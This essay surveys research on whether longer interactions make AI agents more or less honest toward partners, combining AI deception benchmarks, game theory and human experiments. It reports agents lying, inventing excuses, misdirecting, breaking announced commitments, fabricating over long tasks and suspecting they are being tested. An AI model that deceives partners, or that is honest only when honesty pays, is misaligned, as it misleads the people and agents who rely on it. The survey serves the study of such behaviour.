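# Does interaction length change whether AI agents behave honestly toward partners?

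## What makes an interaction long, and how is honesty toward a partner measured?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone by sending messages and operating software. Agents now negotiate and trade with people and other agents, and report to them on work. An agent's partner is the person or other agent that relies on what it says or promises. Many tests of honesty toward a partner last one or a few messages, but real dealings can run for months. Whether the tests' results hold for longer dealings depends on how length affects honesty, so both terms need to be defined first.

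Suppose a buyer asks an agent selling used laptops whether a battery is sound. The agent answers, and the buyer pays. This is a one-shot interaction if the two never deal with each other again and no record of the encounter is passed on. Now suppose the buyer runs a repair shop and orders from the same agent every week for a year. A lie about the first battery will probably be discovered within days, which puts the 51 later orders at risk. But the agent also has 52 chances to lie instead of one, earlier faults to cover up, and a buyer who may have stopped checking after some months.

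### Five things that "length" can mean

The year of sales differs from the single sale in several respects at once, and a researcher who calls a test "long" may have any of these in mind:

- The number of rounds with the same partner. A round is one cycle of messages, choices and results, such as one weekly order. The number of rounds an agent expects still to come is its horizon.
- Whether the end is known. The seller may know that the shop closes on 31 December, or only that any order could be the last.
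- The deliberation budget, meaning the time or reasoning text the agent may use before it answers. This can be large or small in a single sale just as in a year of them.
- The number of steps in the task. Even a single sale takes many steps if the agent has to search the stock, run a diagnostic, book a courier and write a report.
- Cross-episode memory. An episode is one complete run, from first message to last, and some agents carry information about past partners from one episode into the next.

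An experimenter can vary one aspect of an interaction's length while holding the others fixed. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play games of cooperation against each other. After each round, another followed with probability δ, the continuation probability, so no player knew which round would be the last. The horizon, or expected number of further rounds, is δ/(1 − δ). In side experiments, the team set δ to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which lengthened the horizon from 2.3 rounds to 4 and then 9 without changing the game or the models. They also ran one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, which changed the deliberation budget but not the horizon.

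In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) kept the number of rounds and the known end fixed, but varied whether buyers could recognise each seller from round to round. Four seller agents diagnosed the problems of four buyer agents over sixteen rounds, and could cheat them on the treatment or on the bill. Only recognisable sellers could acquire a reputation, which is what partners believe about an agent because of its past conduct.

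A task can also have many steps but only one round. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday errands in simulated apps, such as returning a cabinet bought online, and allowed up to 60 turns for each. The runs averaged 16 turns, but the user made only one request in each, so in terms of reputation these long tasks are one-shot interactions.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each ten-round game a separate memory, so agents could not carry what they had learned about a partner into another game. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents announce whom they will attack, and their memory of their neighbours can be switched on or off. Switching it on left overall deception rates largely unchanged.

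In some designs, several kinds of length vary together. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an agent work through 14 linked tasks for a supervisor agent, with up to three attempts at each. The number of rounds therefore depended on how soon the agent satisfied its supervisor. Weak agents had longer interactions, so any extra deception in longer runs could be due to the agent's weakness as easily as to the length.

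### Lies, concealment, evasion and broken commitments

Deception means causing a partner to believe something the agent takes to be false. The most direct way is to lie, as when a diagnostic shows a failing battery and the seller writes that it is sound. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. The paper takes the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. If the diagnostic software was broken and reported a healthy battery, the seller believed its false statement and made an honest mistake.

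Zhang and colleagues count leaving out an important fact as concealment only if the agent already knew the fact and its report either implied completeness or otherwise called for disclosure. A seller that never ran the diagnostic has not concealed the result, though it may have been careless. Evasion, which most researchers call equivocation, is vague or deflecting wording about a problem the agent has already seen. For example, a seller that knows about a battery problem might answer a question about the battery by talking about the screen. If the seller does not know the battery's condition, the same vagueness is uncertainty. To tell these cases apart, Zhang and colleagues keep a time-ordered record of each run and treat the result of code executed at turn *t* as known to the agent only from turn *t* + 1.

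*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) distinguishes keeping a secret from deceiving. In its simulated workplace, an agent learns that its user refuses to work with a colleague, Bob, for reasons the user wants kept private. When others ask why the user prefers a different task, the researchers count the agent as honest if it openly declines to explain. They count it as deceptive if it invents a scheduling conflict, or if it misdirects by saying only true things but offering some other consideration as the reason. Of 135 agents running on open-weight models that acted on the user's wish to avoid Bob, 107 made false claims or misdirected.

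Researchers disagree about whether dishonesty requires intent. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios rather than check for it in each case. Taraz and colleagues judge only conduct, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of what produced its answer. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes deception as goal-directed and looks for a mismatch between what an agent expresses and either the information it had or the actual state of its environment. Taken literally, the environment criterion would count against the seller with the broken diagnostic. The benchmark mostly avoids this problem because its designers give the agent the relevant facts.

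Commitment breaking means announcing one action to a partner and then taking another, as when a seller promises Friday delivery but ships the laptop to a higher bidder. Whether the promise was also a lie depends on what the seller intended when making it. Shi and colleagues ask each agent for a private plan before it makes its announcement. They call a break premeditated if the agent planned one action, announced another and then followed its plan, and impulsive if it announced what it had planned but then switched. Honest failures, such as a late delivery caused by a courier strike, cannot occur in their games because every action an agent chooses takes effect.

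### Three games

Much of the evidence comes from simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return or keep it. In the sender–receiver game, the sender knows which of two options is better for the receiver and recommends one. The receiver then chooses. The recommendation is cheap talk, a non-binding message that has no direct effect on payoffs.

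| Game | What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| | Only the first cooperates | 0 | 3 |
| | Only the second cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Trust game | First invests, second shares | 10 | 10 |
| | First invests, second keeps | 0 | 20 |
| | First does not invest, second chose to share | 6 | 2 |
| | First does not invest, second chose to keep | 4 | 4 |
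| Sender–receiver game | Receiver (second) takes option A | 5 | 10 |
| | Receiver (second) takes option B | 10 | 5 |

The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game come from Tewolde and colleagues. Their players choose at the same time, whereas in many versions of the trust game the second player sees the investment first. The sender–receiver numbers are only an illustration, in which a sender gives up 5 points if it truthfully recommends option A and the receiver believes it.

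### Why cooperation is a different measure

Only the sender–receiver game includes a message. A player who defects in a plain prisoner's dilemma is selfish but has not lied. Researchers measure honesty in such games by adding an announcement before the move. Honesty and cooperation can then differ, since a player who announces a defection and then defects is honest but uncooperative.

Agents can break their commitments at similar rates and still differ in how well they cooperate, as happened in the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games that Shi and colleagues ran. Five agents split a restaurant bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announced commitments 98.4% of the time, and groups of GPT-5.2 agents 96.7%. But the Llama agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which is the cooperative choice, and earned 2.99 points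 each out of the 3.00 available when everyone orders the cheap meal. The GPT agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00, the payoff when everybody defects.

By contrast, announcements became more truthful in groups that mixed GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. In the opening round, about 90% of agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. Three rounds later, every announcement was true because the agents still ordered the expensive meal but now announced it. Recording only the orders would have missed this change.

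### Two ways to score honesty

Researchers can score honesty by comparing a message with something they can establish separately, such as a fact, a plan or an action. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with customer-service agents in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. Before any conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, for instance a refund to the original card. In the conversation that follows, the agent has a business reason to deny the refund. The researchers score that conversation only if the model answered the neutral question correctly, so a false denial is hard to attribute to ignorance.

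An easier but cruder method is to compare agents' announcements with their actions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* matches each announced move with the move the agent then made, and reports that 44% of announcements were dishonest even when the rules did not permit lying. That figure includes threats the agent never carried out as well as peaceful promises followed by an attack, and matching alone cannot distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Reading the agent's private plan helps to distinguish them, but Shi and colleagues concede that the plan is also generated text and may not reflect what drives the action.

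The more serious weakness is that a comparison needs a definite claim, so it misses evasion and omission. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of cases and so scored 73.4%. Yet no model they compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. At least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases must therefore have been evasions, refusals or questions on which it held no stable belief, and all of these raised its score.

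The alternative is to have a judge, usually another language model, read the transcript and decide whether the agent was honest. A judge can notice an omission, or a contradiction between messages many rounds apart, but its verdict is an opinion and needs to be checked against human judgments. In *DecepEval*, Xu and colleagues checked 100 verdicts against human volunteers and found 97% agreement. Most of the disagreements were over concealment, which is one of the main reasons for using a judge. In *LH-Deception*, Xu and colleagues compared their judge with three expert annotators over 155 rounds and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.732, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They suspect that the judge is slightly too quick to see deception. In one case it called a proposed threshold a fabrication because the number was not in the source file, while a human reader considered it an ordinary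 suggestion.

Judges also handle doubt differently. The *LH-Deception* judge must answer true or false even in borderline cases, while the *AgentDecept* judge may abstain and reached no decisive verdict on 15% of the runs by GPT-6 Astra. These differences, along with differences in tasks, make rates from different benchmarks very hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report no deception in 472 judged runs by Claude Opus 5. In the long-horizon tasks of *DecepEval*, a different judge found the same model deceptive 58% of the time under neutral conditions and 83% of the time under pressure or temptation. Because the tasks also differ, I would not attribute that gap to judge error alone.

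### Two rival claims about short tests

Xu and colleagues argue in *LH-Deception* that short tests miss deception that needs time. An agent cannot cover up an earlier failure if there wasn't one, or exploit trust it has had no time to earn. They describe a "chain of deception", in which an agent drifts from its instructions over several rounds and ends up fabricating information. If they are right, an honest answer in a short test is weak evidence that the agent will stay honest over a long interaction.

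The rival claim is that short tests exaggerate deception, because an agent loses nothing by lying to someone it will never meet again. The reasoning comes from game theory, in which future dealings can, under some conditions, be worth more than the gain from a lie. Tewolde and colleagues offer indirect support. Across their four games, the models' average payoff was 7% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation in single encounters, and 59% when the same players met repeatedly. But these results concern cooperation, which can be a poor guide to honesty, as the Diner's Dilemma shows.

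The claims that short tests miss deception and that they exaggerate it could both be true, because they are largely about different kinds of length. The first relies on task steps and accumulated trust, and the second on the horizon. They conflict when an experimenter adds rounds with the same partner and changes nothing else. The result should then depend on the agent, since a strategic agent, which is truthful only when honesty benefits it, should respond to the horizon, while an agent that is truthful regardless should behave the same at any length. Adding rounds also complicates the comparison by giving more chances to catch at least one lie.

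Economists often use one-shot, anonymous tests deliberately. A participant sends a single message to a stranger who will never learn the sender's name. No reward or punishment can follow, so any truth-telling against the sender's interest must come from something else, such as a dislike of lying. The test measures how honest participants are when honesty brings no reward, and a low score does not exaggerate their dishonesty in that situation. It does not measure how they would treat a regular customer. The design is harder to reproduce with AI agents, because an agent that suspects a test may behave as if it had an audience, even if it will never meet its partner again. Taraz and colleagues often saw their agents state this suspicion.

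## When does a longer future make honesty pay?

A strategic agent that won't meet its partner again tells the truth only as far as their interests match. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how far that is in a version of the sender–receiver game where the sender knows the value of some quantity and the two players want somewhat different actions. The sender reports only a range in which the value lies, and its message is more informative when their preferences are more alike.

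The following case comes from *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a repair agent inspects a laptop and reports its wear on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants to spend an amount equal to the wear, but the agent would like the owner to spend 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount it prefers. If the owner took exact reports at face value, the agent would add 0.1 to them, so exact reports are not credible. The agent can credibly convey only whether the wear is above or below 0.3. The owner then spends 0.15 on hearing "below" and 0.65 on hearing "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent that finds wear of exactly 0.3 would like the owner to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. With less wear it prefers to say "below", and with more it prefers to say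 "above".

The seller of used laptops is harder to believe, because it wants the sale whatever the state of the battery. If writing "the battery is sound" made a sale more likely, the seller would write it every time, and the buyer would learn nothing. Economists call this babbling, where the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. But the seller can still be truthful when it has nothing to gain from lying. If it has two laptops in stock and the buyer wants at most one, it can honestly say which is better. In Wolitzky's version of this example, doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

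### The basic condition

Now let the seller and the buyer, a repair shop, meet again. The seller earns v from each order while the shop trusts it, and a lie brings an extra g. The shop discovers the lie with probability q before the next order. It then never trusts the seller again, and the seller earns nothing more. With continuation probability d, the later orders are worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). A lie gains g for certain and forfeits that sum with probability q. Honesty therefore pays when

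q · d · v/(1 − d) ≥ g.

Since d/(1 − d) is the horizon, this condition requires a horizon of at least g/(qv) further rounds. Lying at every order has the same threshold as lying once, because a seller that gets away with the first lie faces the same choice again.

When v = 1 and g = 3, and the shop discovers every lie, honesty pays only if d is at least 0.75, which means an average of at least three more orders after the present one. If the shop discovers half the lies, d must be at least about 0.86, or six more orders on average. If it discovers one in ten, the seller needs an average of 30 more orders.

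Slow discovery has a similar effect. If every lie is discovered, but only after two more orders, a seller can lie three times before the shop reacts. To keep the seller honest, d must then be at least 0.91, a horizon of about ten. So a long relationship does little to encourage honesty if the partner can't check or checks late. The gain from lying matters just as much. Deterring a lie worth ten times more takes a horizon ten times longer, so a seller that is honest about single batteries may still lie about a bulk order.

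The condition assumes that the shop never mistakes an honest seller for a liar. *Lectures 5—6* (Wolitzky, 2024) covers a case where such mistakes are possible. Two partners cannot see each other's effort, only a joint result that is sometimes bad by chance. If they stop cooperating for good after the first bad result, chance will eventually end their cooperation even if neither shirks. The more weight they give to distant rounds, the closer their average payoff falls to what they would earn if both always shirked.

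Partners do better if they forgive a bad result some of the time, but not so often that shirking becomes worthwhile. Suppose each earns 2 per round when both work, and a shirker gains 1 more. Good results come 90% of the time when both work and 50% of the time when one shirks. The best arrangement in which both always act alike then gives each 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75 per round on average. A longer horizon does not raise that figure, but better evidence of shirking would.

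### A known last round

Everything so far relies on there being some chance of another order. Suppose instead that both sides know order 52 is the last, that both care only about their own payoff, and that both know this about each other. Game theorists then reason backwards from the end:

1. At order 52 the seller has no later trust to lose, so it lies whenever a lie would pay.
2. The shop foresees this and disregards whatever the seller writes about order 52.
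3. At order 51 the seller again has nothing to lose, since the shop will disregard it at order 52 whatever it does now. It lies, and the shop foresees that too.
4. The same reasoning applies to order 50, then 49, and so on back to the first.

This argument, called backward induction, doesn't depend on the number 52, so the prediction is the same for a known horizon of 5,200 orders as for a single sale. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets out the same argument for the prisoner's dilemma, where it implies that both players defect in every round.

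The shop's foresight matters as much as the seller's selfishness. Suppose a naive shop discovers every lie but trusts the seller until it finds one. With the numbers above, lying at order 51 would gain the seller 3 but lose it the last order, which is worth 4 if it plans to lie then. So the seller stays honest until order 52. If the shop discovers only half the lies, the seller starts lying one order earlier. Researchers call such a late fall in honesty an end-game effect. Honesty unravels all the way to the first order only because the shop anticipates the last lie, the seller anticipates the shop's reaction, and so on through 52 layers of reasoning.

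This chain of expectations holds only if each side knows the number of rounds, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from this shared knowledge can make cooperation possible.

Backward induction can also fail when the one-round game has more than one equilibrium. Players can then cooperate early because they will punish a defector by playing the worse equilibrium at the end, as Bonatti (2015) illustrates with a two-stage game. For example, at the repair agent's last inspection, the agent and the owner can either use the "above or below 0.3" message or babble, and the message is better for each of them by about 0.05. Exaggerating at an earlier inspection gains the agent at most 0.01. If the owner always learns the true wear afterwards, and would ignore the agent's later reports after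 catching an exaggeration, exact reporting at every inspection except the last can be an equilibrium. A known end rules out honesty completely only where interests conflict as sharply as the laptop seller's and the buyer's do.

### How a little doubt restores cooperation

In experiments, people often cooperated for many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, even though backward induction implies they should not. Kreps and colleagues showed that self-interested players could do this if one was slightly unsure what kind of player the other was. In their main model, the first player thinks there is a small chance that the second can only play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the first player's previous move.

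The second player is in fact self-interested. If it defects without provocation, it reveals that it is not playing tit for tat, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, the second player would lose more from this mutual defection than it would gain by defecting first, so it imitates tit for tat. The first player does well by cooperating in return.

Kreps and colleagues give a formula for how long this must last. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, a 10% chance of tit for tat means that the self-interested player is certain to imitate it whenever more than 82 rounds remain. With a 1% chance, the figure is 802. At 10%, the player therefore imitates tit for tat for at least the first 918 rounds of a 1,000-round game, but the formula guarantees nothing in a 50-round game. Cooperation may last much longer, since Kreps and colleagues say their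 bounds are loose. The number of rounds with any defection also has an upper limit, which depends on the chance of tit for tat and the payoffs but not on the game's length, so the maximum share of such rounds shrinks as the game gets longer.

Doubt about what the other player knows can be enough to sustain honest behavior, even when neither player doubts the other's character. If both players are self-interested and each knows that the other is, but the second is unsure whether the first knows, the second still gains by pretending to be honest. The first then pretends to believe it, because the first gains too.

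The result is weaker if the only doubt is whether the other player enjoys mutual cooperation. In that case, both players must have this doubt, and cooperation is still only one of several possible outcomes.

If a partner thinks an agent might be truthful regardless of what it gains, a strategic agent has reason to act that way, at least until the end approaches. In Sobel's 1985 model, as *Honestly Dishonest* summarises it, even an enemy can be truthful in order to pass for a friend. Honesty early in a long interaction is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent is truthful by disposition or strategic. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

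### A long future permits honesty and distrust alike

When a game has no known last round, many more outcomes become possible. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a general version of the folk theorem, which describes these outcomes. For any average payoffs the players could reach together, some equilibrium yields those payoffs if each player gets more than the least the others can hold it to and the players give enough weight to the future. In the two-player version, after any deviation, both players switch to the moves that hurt each other most for long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating.

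Permanent honesty can be one of these outcomes, and so can honesty every other week. Permanent distrust is also an equilibrium, however long the horizon. If the shop never believes the seller, the seller gains nothing by telling the truth, and the shop is right to ignore worthless reports. The theorem therefore gives the conditions under which honesty is possible but does not predict that agents will be honest, so agents that lie throughout a long game do not contradict it.

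Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that slight doubt about whether a player is rational does not narrow the range of possible outcomes in long games with a known end. They could produce the whole range again by varying the kind of irrational player the others suspect. The encouraging result of Kreps and colleagues therefore depends a good deal on their choice of tit for tat as the suspected strategy.

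A long future can support honest reporting even when nobody checks the reports. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, studied senders that, like the laptop seller, care only about what the receiver does. Messages in a single round may convey nothing, but if the players are patient enough, the receiver can make well-informed decisions in almost every round. The receiver keeps a running total of what the sender has earned from past decisions. When the total drifts from a target, the receiver ignores all messages for a while and acts to bring it back. The sender ends up with the same total whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie.

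The agent has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to tell the truth, which is a weakness. Wolitzky has a similar worry about one-shot models in which the sender is indifferent between messages, because a small unrelated preference could then determine what it says.

The receiver can also check how often the sender uses each message. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, showed that this restrains a sender even if it never learns what the receiver did. The receiver sets a quota for each message, and favourable reports beyond the quota have no effect. Margaria and Smolin doubt that such tests work on a sender that cares only about the receiver's actions, since it would send its favourable reports early, whatever the truth. But Jain's definition of equilibrium allows very small gains from deviating, and the gain from sending favourable reports early is that small when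 players are very patient.

But a seller can meet a quota without being honest. Suppose one laptop in three has a sound battery, and the shop scores 1 for each right decision (buying a sound laptop or refusing a bad one) and 0 for each wrong one. With no information, the shop refuses every laptop and averages 2/3. Jain's theorem allows an outcome in which the seller does as well as it could by committing to a reporting policy in advance. In that outcome, the seller describes two laptops in three as sound, and half of those descriptions are false. The shop still averages 2/3, the same as with no information.

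### When both sides would rather forgive

Now suppose the shop learns the truth about every laptop after deciding whether to buy it. If the shop threatens to ignore the seller permanently after one lie, a seller that is patient enough will report truthfully, and the shop will average a perfect 1. But carrying out the threat hurts both of them. Since they can talk, either could propose starting over, and a seller that expects the shop to agree has little reason to fear being caught.

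In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) asked how much the receiver can gain when its threats have to survive renegotiation. They considered only equilibria in which the players never reach a situation that is worse for both than another situation in the same equilibrium. A punishment must then leave the receiver at least as well off as before the lie. If the receiver was already getting the full benefit of the truth, this is possible only if the sender keeps telling the truth and the receiver keeps acting on it, which does not punish the sender. Kivinen and Kuzmics conclude that the receiver gets clearly less than the full benefit, however patient the players are.

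In the laptop example, the shop's average must stay below 5/6, but it can come close by acting on the seller's reports three quarters of the time and buying regardless of the report the rest of the time. The extra purchases reward the seller for honesty, and the shop can withdraw them after a lie. It can then act on reports about half the time and refuse every laptop otherwise. The shop does no worse this way than under the usual arrangement, so it has no reason to agree to go back.

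This result limits how much the shop gains from the truth, but not how truthful the seller is. In the arrangement just described, the seller never lies as long as both sides keep to it. The shop and the seller could reach the same payoffs if the seller called a quarter of the bad batteries sound and the shop acted on every report. The shop would buy equally many bad laptops in both cases, but a test that scores only messages would rate the first seller perfectly honest and the second dishonest.

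The limit also depends on the receiver being unable to punish the sender without much harm to itself. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a minister who cannot dismiss the only official with the facts. In one of their examples, the receiver can hurt the sender without harming itself, and full truth-telling survives renegotiation. A shop with an equally good second supplier would probably be in that position.

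### What the theory predicts for each kind of length

In theory, cooperation with the same partner becomes possible once the continuation probability reaches a threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, that threshold is 0.5, because an agent that defects gains 1 now and can lose 1 in every later round. Tewolde and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 0.9, all above the threshold. Raising the value within this range leaves more room for error, but the theory gives no firm reason to expect more cooperation. This assumes that the agent cares about later rounds, since every interaction is in effect one-shot for an agent that gives them no weight.

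Packing more rounds into the same period may not help either. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 8* that faster rounds make the next round matter more but provide less evidence of cheating in each one. How large a gain from cheating can be deterred by future play depends on the horizon multiplied by how detectable the cheating is. If an agent sends ten times as many messages an hour but evidence of lies arrives at the same hourly rate, the two effects cancel out.

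When the interaction has a fixed end, the prediction depends on who knows which round is last. If an experimenter tells both players, honesty can break down from the first round. If only the agent knows, its partner has no reason to withdraw trust in advance, so the agent's lies should cluster in the final rounds.

When partners change from one episode to the next, an agent's own memory matters less than what its next partner can find out. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which one player can give up c so that another gains b, and no pair meets twice. With no shared record, self-interested players never help. With a public record, or honest gossip from those who received help or were refused it, helping can last if players value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. If players know when the game will end, helping breaks down even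 when everyone can see the full record. In all of these cases, nobody ever helping is also an equilibrium. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* applies the idea to advice. A patient adviser meets each client only once, but later clients can see the record, so the adviser has a reason to protect their trust.

Cooperation is still possible without a record of past behavior if the members of a fixed group keep meeting at random. Wolitzky describes a 1992 result by Kandori in which everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, until the defection spreads back to the player who began it. In a very large group, this takes too long to deter anyone.

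The theory is much less informative about the number of steps in a task. However, Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004, in a model that Wolitzky also covers, that more messages before a single decision can help. In the repair example, the agent first says whether the wear is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery gives the agent a 5/9 chance to say whether it is also above 0.4. An agent that finds little wear would rather admit it at once than enter the lottery, because the owner would spend 0.6 if the agent lost. Both sides do better on average than with one message. But the payoffs in these models are fixed from the start, so an agent never has a mistake to hide halfway through a task.

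These models have no deliberation budget, because their players work out the best strategy instantly. An agent with little time to think might never reason back from round 52 to round 1, and so stay honest for longer than one that thinks the game through. But it might equally fail to see that lying now would lose it later orders.

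## Are people more honest when they expect to meet again?

People often tell the truth even when lying would be profitable and nobody could catch them, unlike the theory's strategic seller, who lies whenever it is profitable. Any effect of expecting to meet again therefore has to be measured against how honest people already are in a single encounter.

### How much people lie when no future is at stake

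In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Gneezy (2005) had pairs of students play a sender–receiver game once, for money. The receiver never saw the amounts. When a lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When the same $1 gain cost the receiver $10, 17% lied, and when the gain and the cost were both $10, 52% lied.

Some of this restraint could be generosity rather than a dislike of lying. To test this, Gneezy had other students choose directly between the same options, without sending a message. The shares who chose the option that favoured themselves were 66%, 42% and 90%, each well above the corresponding lying rate. Evidently, many people who would take the extra money directly would not lie to get it.

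Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, argue that guilt explains this pattern better than a fixed dislike of lying, which would be the same however much harm the lie did. If they are right, a long relationship could make people more honest even without the prospect of future business, because a long-time customer expects more and is let down more by a lie.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical study, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for some numbers than for others. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate how much the group lied by comparing its reports with what a fair die would produce. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this barely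 changed when they reported up to 50 times.

These participants had no partner who could check a report or retaliate, so the result separates the effect of having more chances to lie from the effect of expecting to meet a partner again. More chances alone seem to have little effect on the share of reports that are lies. A seller with 52 chances to lie will probably tell more lies than a seller with one, but this result gives no reason to expect that a larger share of its statements will be lies.

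### More rounds or an uncertain end?

A game that continues with probability 3/4 after each round lasts longer than a single encounter, four rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the effect of length from that of not knowing when the game will end. In half the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, players knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the random games.

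The 390 participants, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money and met a new partner in every game. The table shows the percentage who cooperated. It excludes the first three games under each set of rules, when people were still learning.

| Average length | Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Known | 10 | – | – |
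| 2 rounds | Known | 13 | 7 | – |
| 2 rounds | Random | 31 | 26 | 13 |
| 4 rounds | Known | 35 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 rounds | Random | 46 | 41 | 35 |

In the last of four known rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single encounter. When the game might still continue, 35% of players in a fourth round cooperated. The two groups already differed in the first round, when both expected the same number of rounds to come. Some players apparently foresaw that cooperation would break down and acted on it early. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel later asked players what they thought their partners would do. The players' answers were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently in the two kinds of game.

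Dal Bó ran an additional experiment to test the possible objection that people in the random games simply expected those games to last longer. About 93% of participants guessed the correct average length or less.

Dal Bó also tested whether the threshold predicted by theory affects cooperation, using two versions of the game that differed only in what players earned when they made the same choice. Two cooperators earned 75 points each in the first version and 65 in the second, while two defectors earned 45 each in the first and 35 in the second. In theory, sustaining mutual cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.45 in the first version and 0.54 in the second. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated 19% of the time in the first version but only 3% of the time in the second. So the threshold does affect how people play, although mutual cooperation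 was uncommon even above it.

### People learn what a long future is worth

The first experiments with random endings, in 1978 and 1983, found weaker and less consistent effects. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) attribute most of this to inexperience, since the early participants played one repeated game under each set of rules, against a programmed opponent. Their survey pools 15 later papers in which 2,415 people played many games each, and estimates how first-round cooperation depends on the probability that the game continues after each round.

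For one typical set of payoffs, raising that probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts estimated cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, from 30% to 69% in their seventh, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Experienced players cooperate less than beginners when the game is likely to be short and more when it is likely to be long. An experiment that gives each participant one long game and one short game will therefore understate how much length matters to people who know the situation well. The same may be true of experiments on AI agents that start every episode without memory of earlier ones, unless the agents have already learned this in training.

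Players don't always cooperate, even when they are likely enough to meet again that theory allows mutual cooperation. In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated under those conditions, compared with 14% where theory doesn't allow it. Rates also varied widely among the games where theory allows cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute much of this variation to the risk of cooperating with someone who defects.

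The prisoner's dilemma in the first section has a threshold of 0.5. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only when the continuation probability is at least 2/3. In the pooled experiments, 56% of players cooperated in their seventh game when the game met this stricter condition, compared with 16% when it did not.

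The evidence on known and random endings is also more mixed than Dal Bó's experiment alone suggests. In trust games, which are closer to honest dealing, Engle-Warnick and Slonim found more trust and trustworthiness with a random end, but only after people had played about 40 games. Lugovskyy and colleagues studied games where players contribute to a common pot. Contributions were no higher with a random end, although they fell more steeply when the end was known. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that experienced people behave differently in the two cases, but that researchers don't yet know exactly when they do.

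### Why a longer game helps even when everyone knows the end

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and found that first-round cooperation depended on the number of rounds. This contradicts backward induction, which predicts that a known end will eliminate cooperation in ten rounds as fully as in two. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games. In four-round games it was low and fell as people gained experience, while in games of eight or ten rounds it rose with experience. Last-round cooperation was near zero or soon became low in most of the experiments.

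A common explanation is that people can't reason backwards through so many rounds. Another, from Embrey and colleagues, is that a longer game raises what two cooperators can earn together, while the loss from trusting the wrong person in the first round stays the same. The payoffs from the first section illustrate this for someone choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until the partner defects. In a two-round game, cooperating never does better than defecting, however confident they are that the partner will cooperate too. In a four-round game, cooperating does better if they put the chance of a cooperative partner above one in three, and in a ten-round game above one in nine.

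Embrey and colleagues tested this explanation in a new experiment with two games that differed in length but had payoffs chosen to make cooperation equally attractive. First-round cooperation was similar in both. Adding rounds therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, so a long series of trivial transactions may encourage less cooperation than a short series of important ones.

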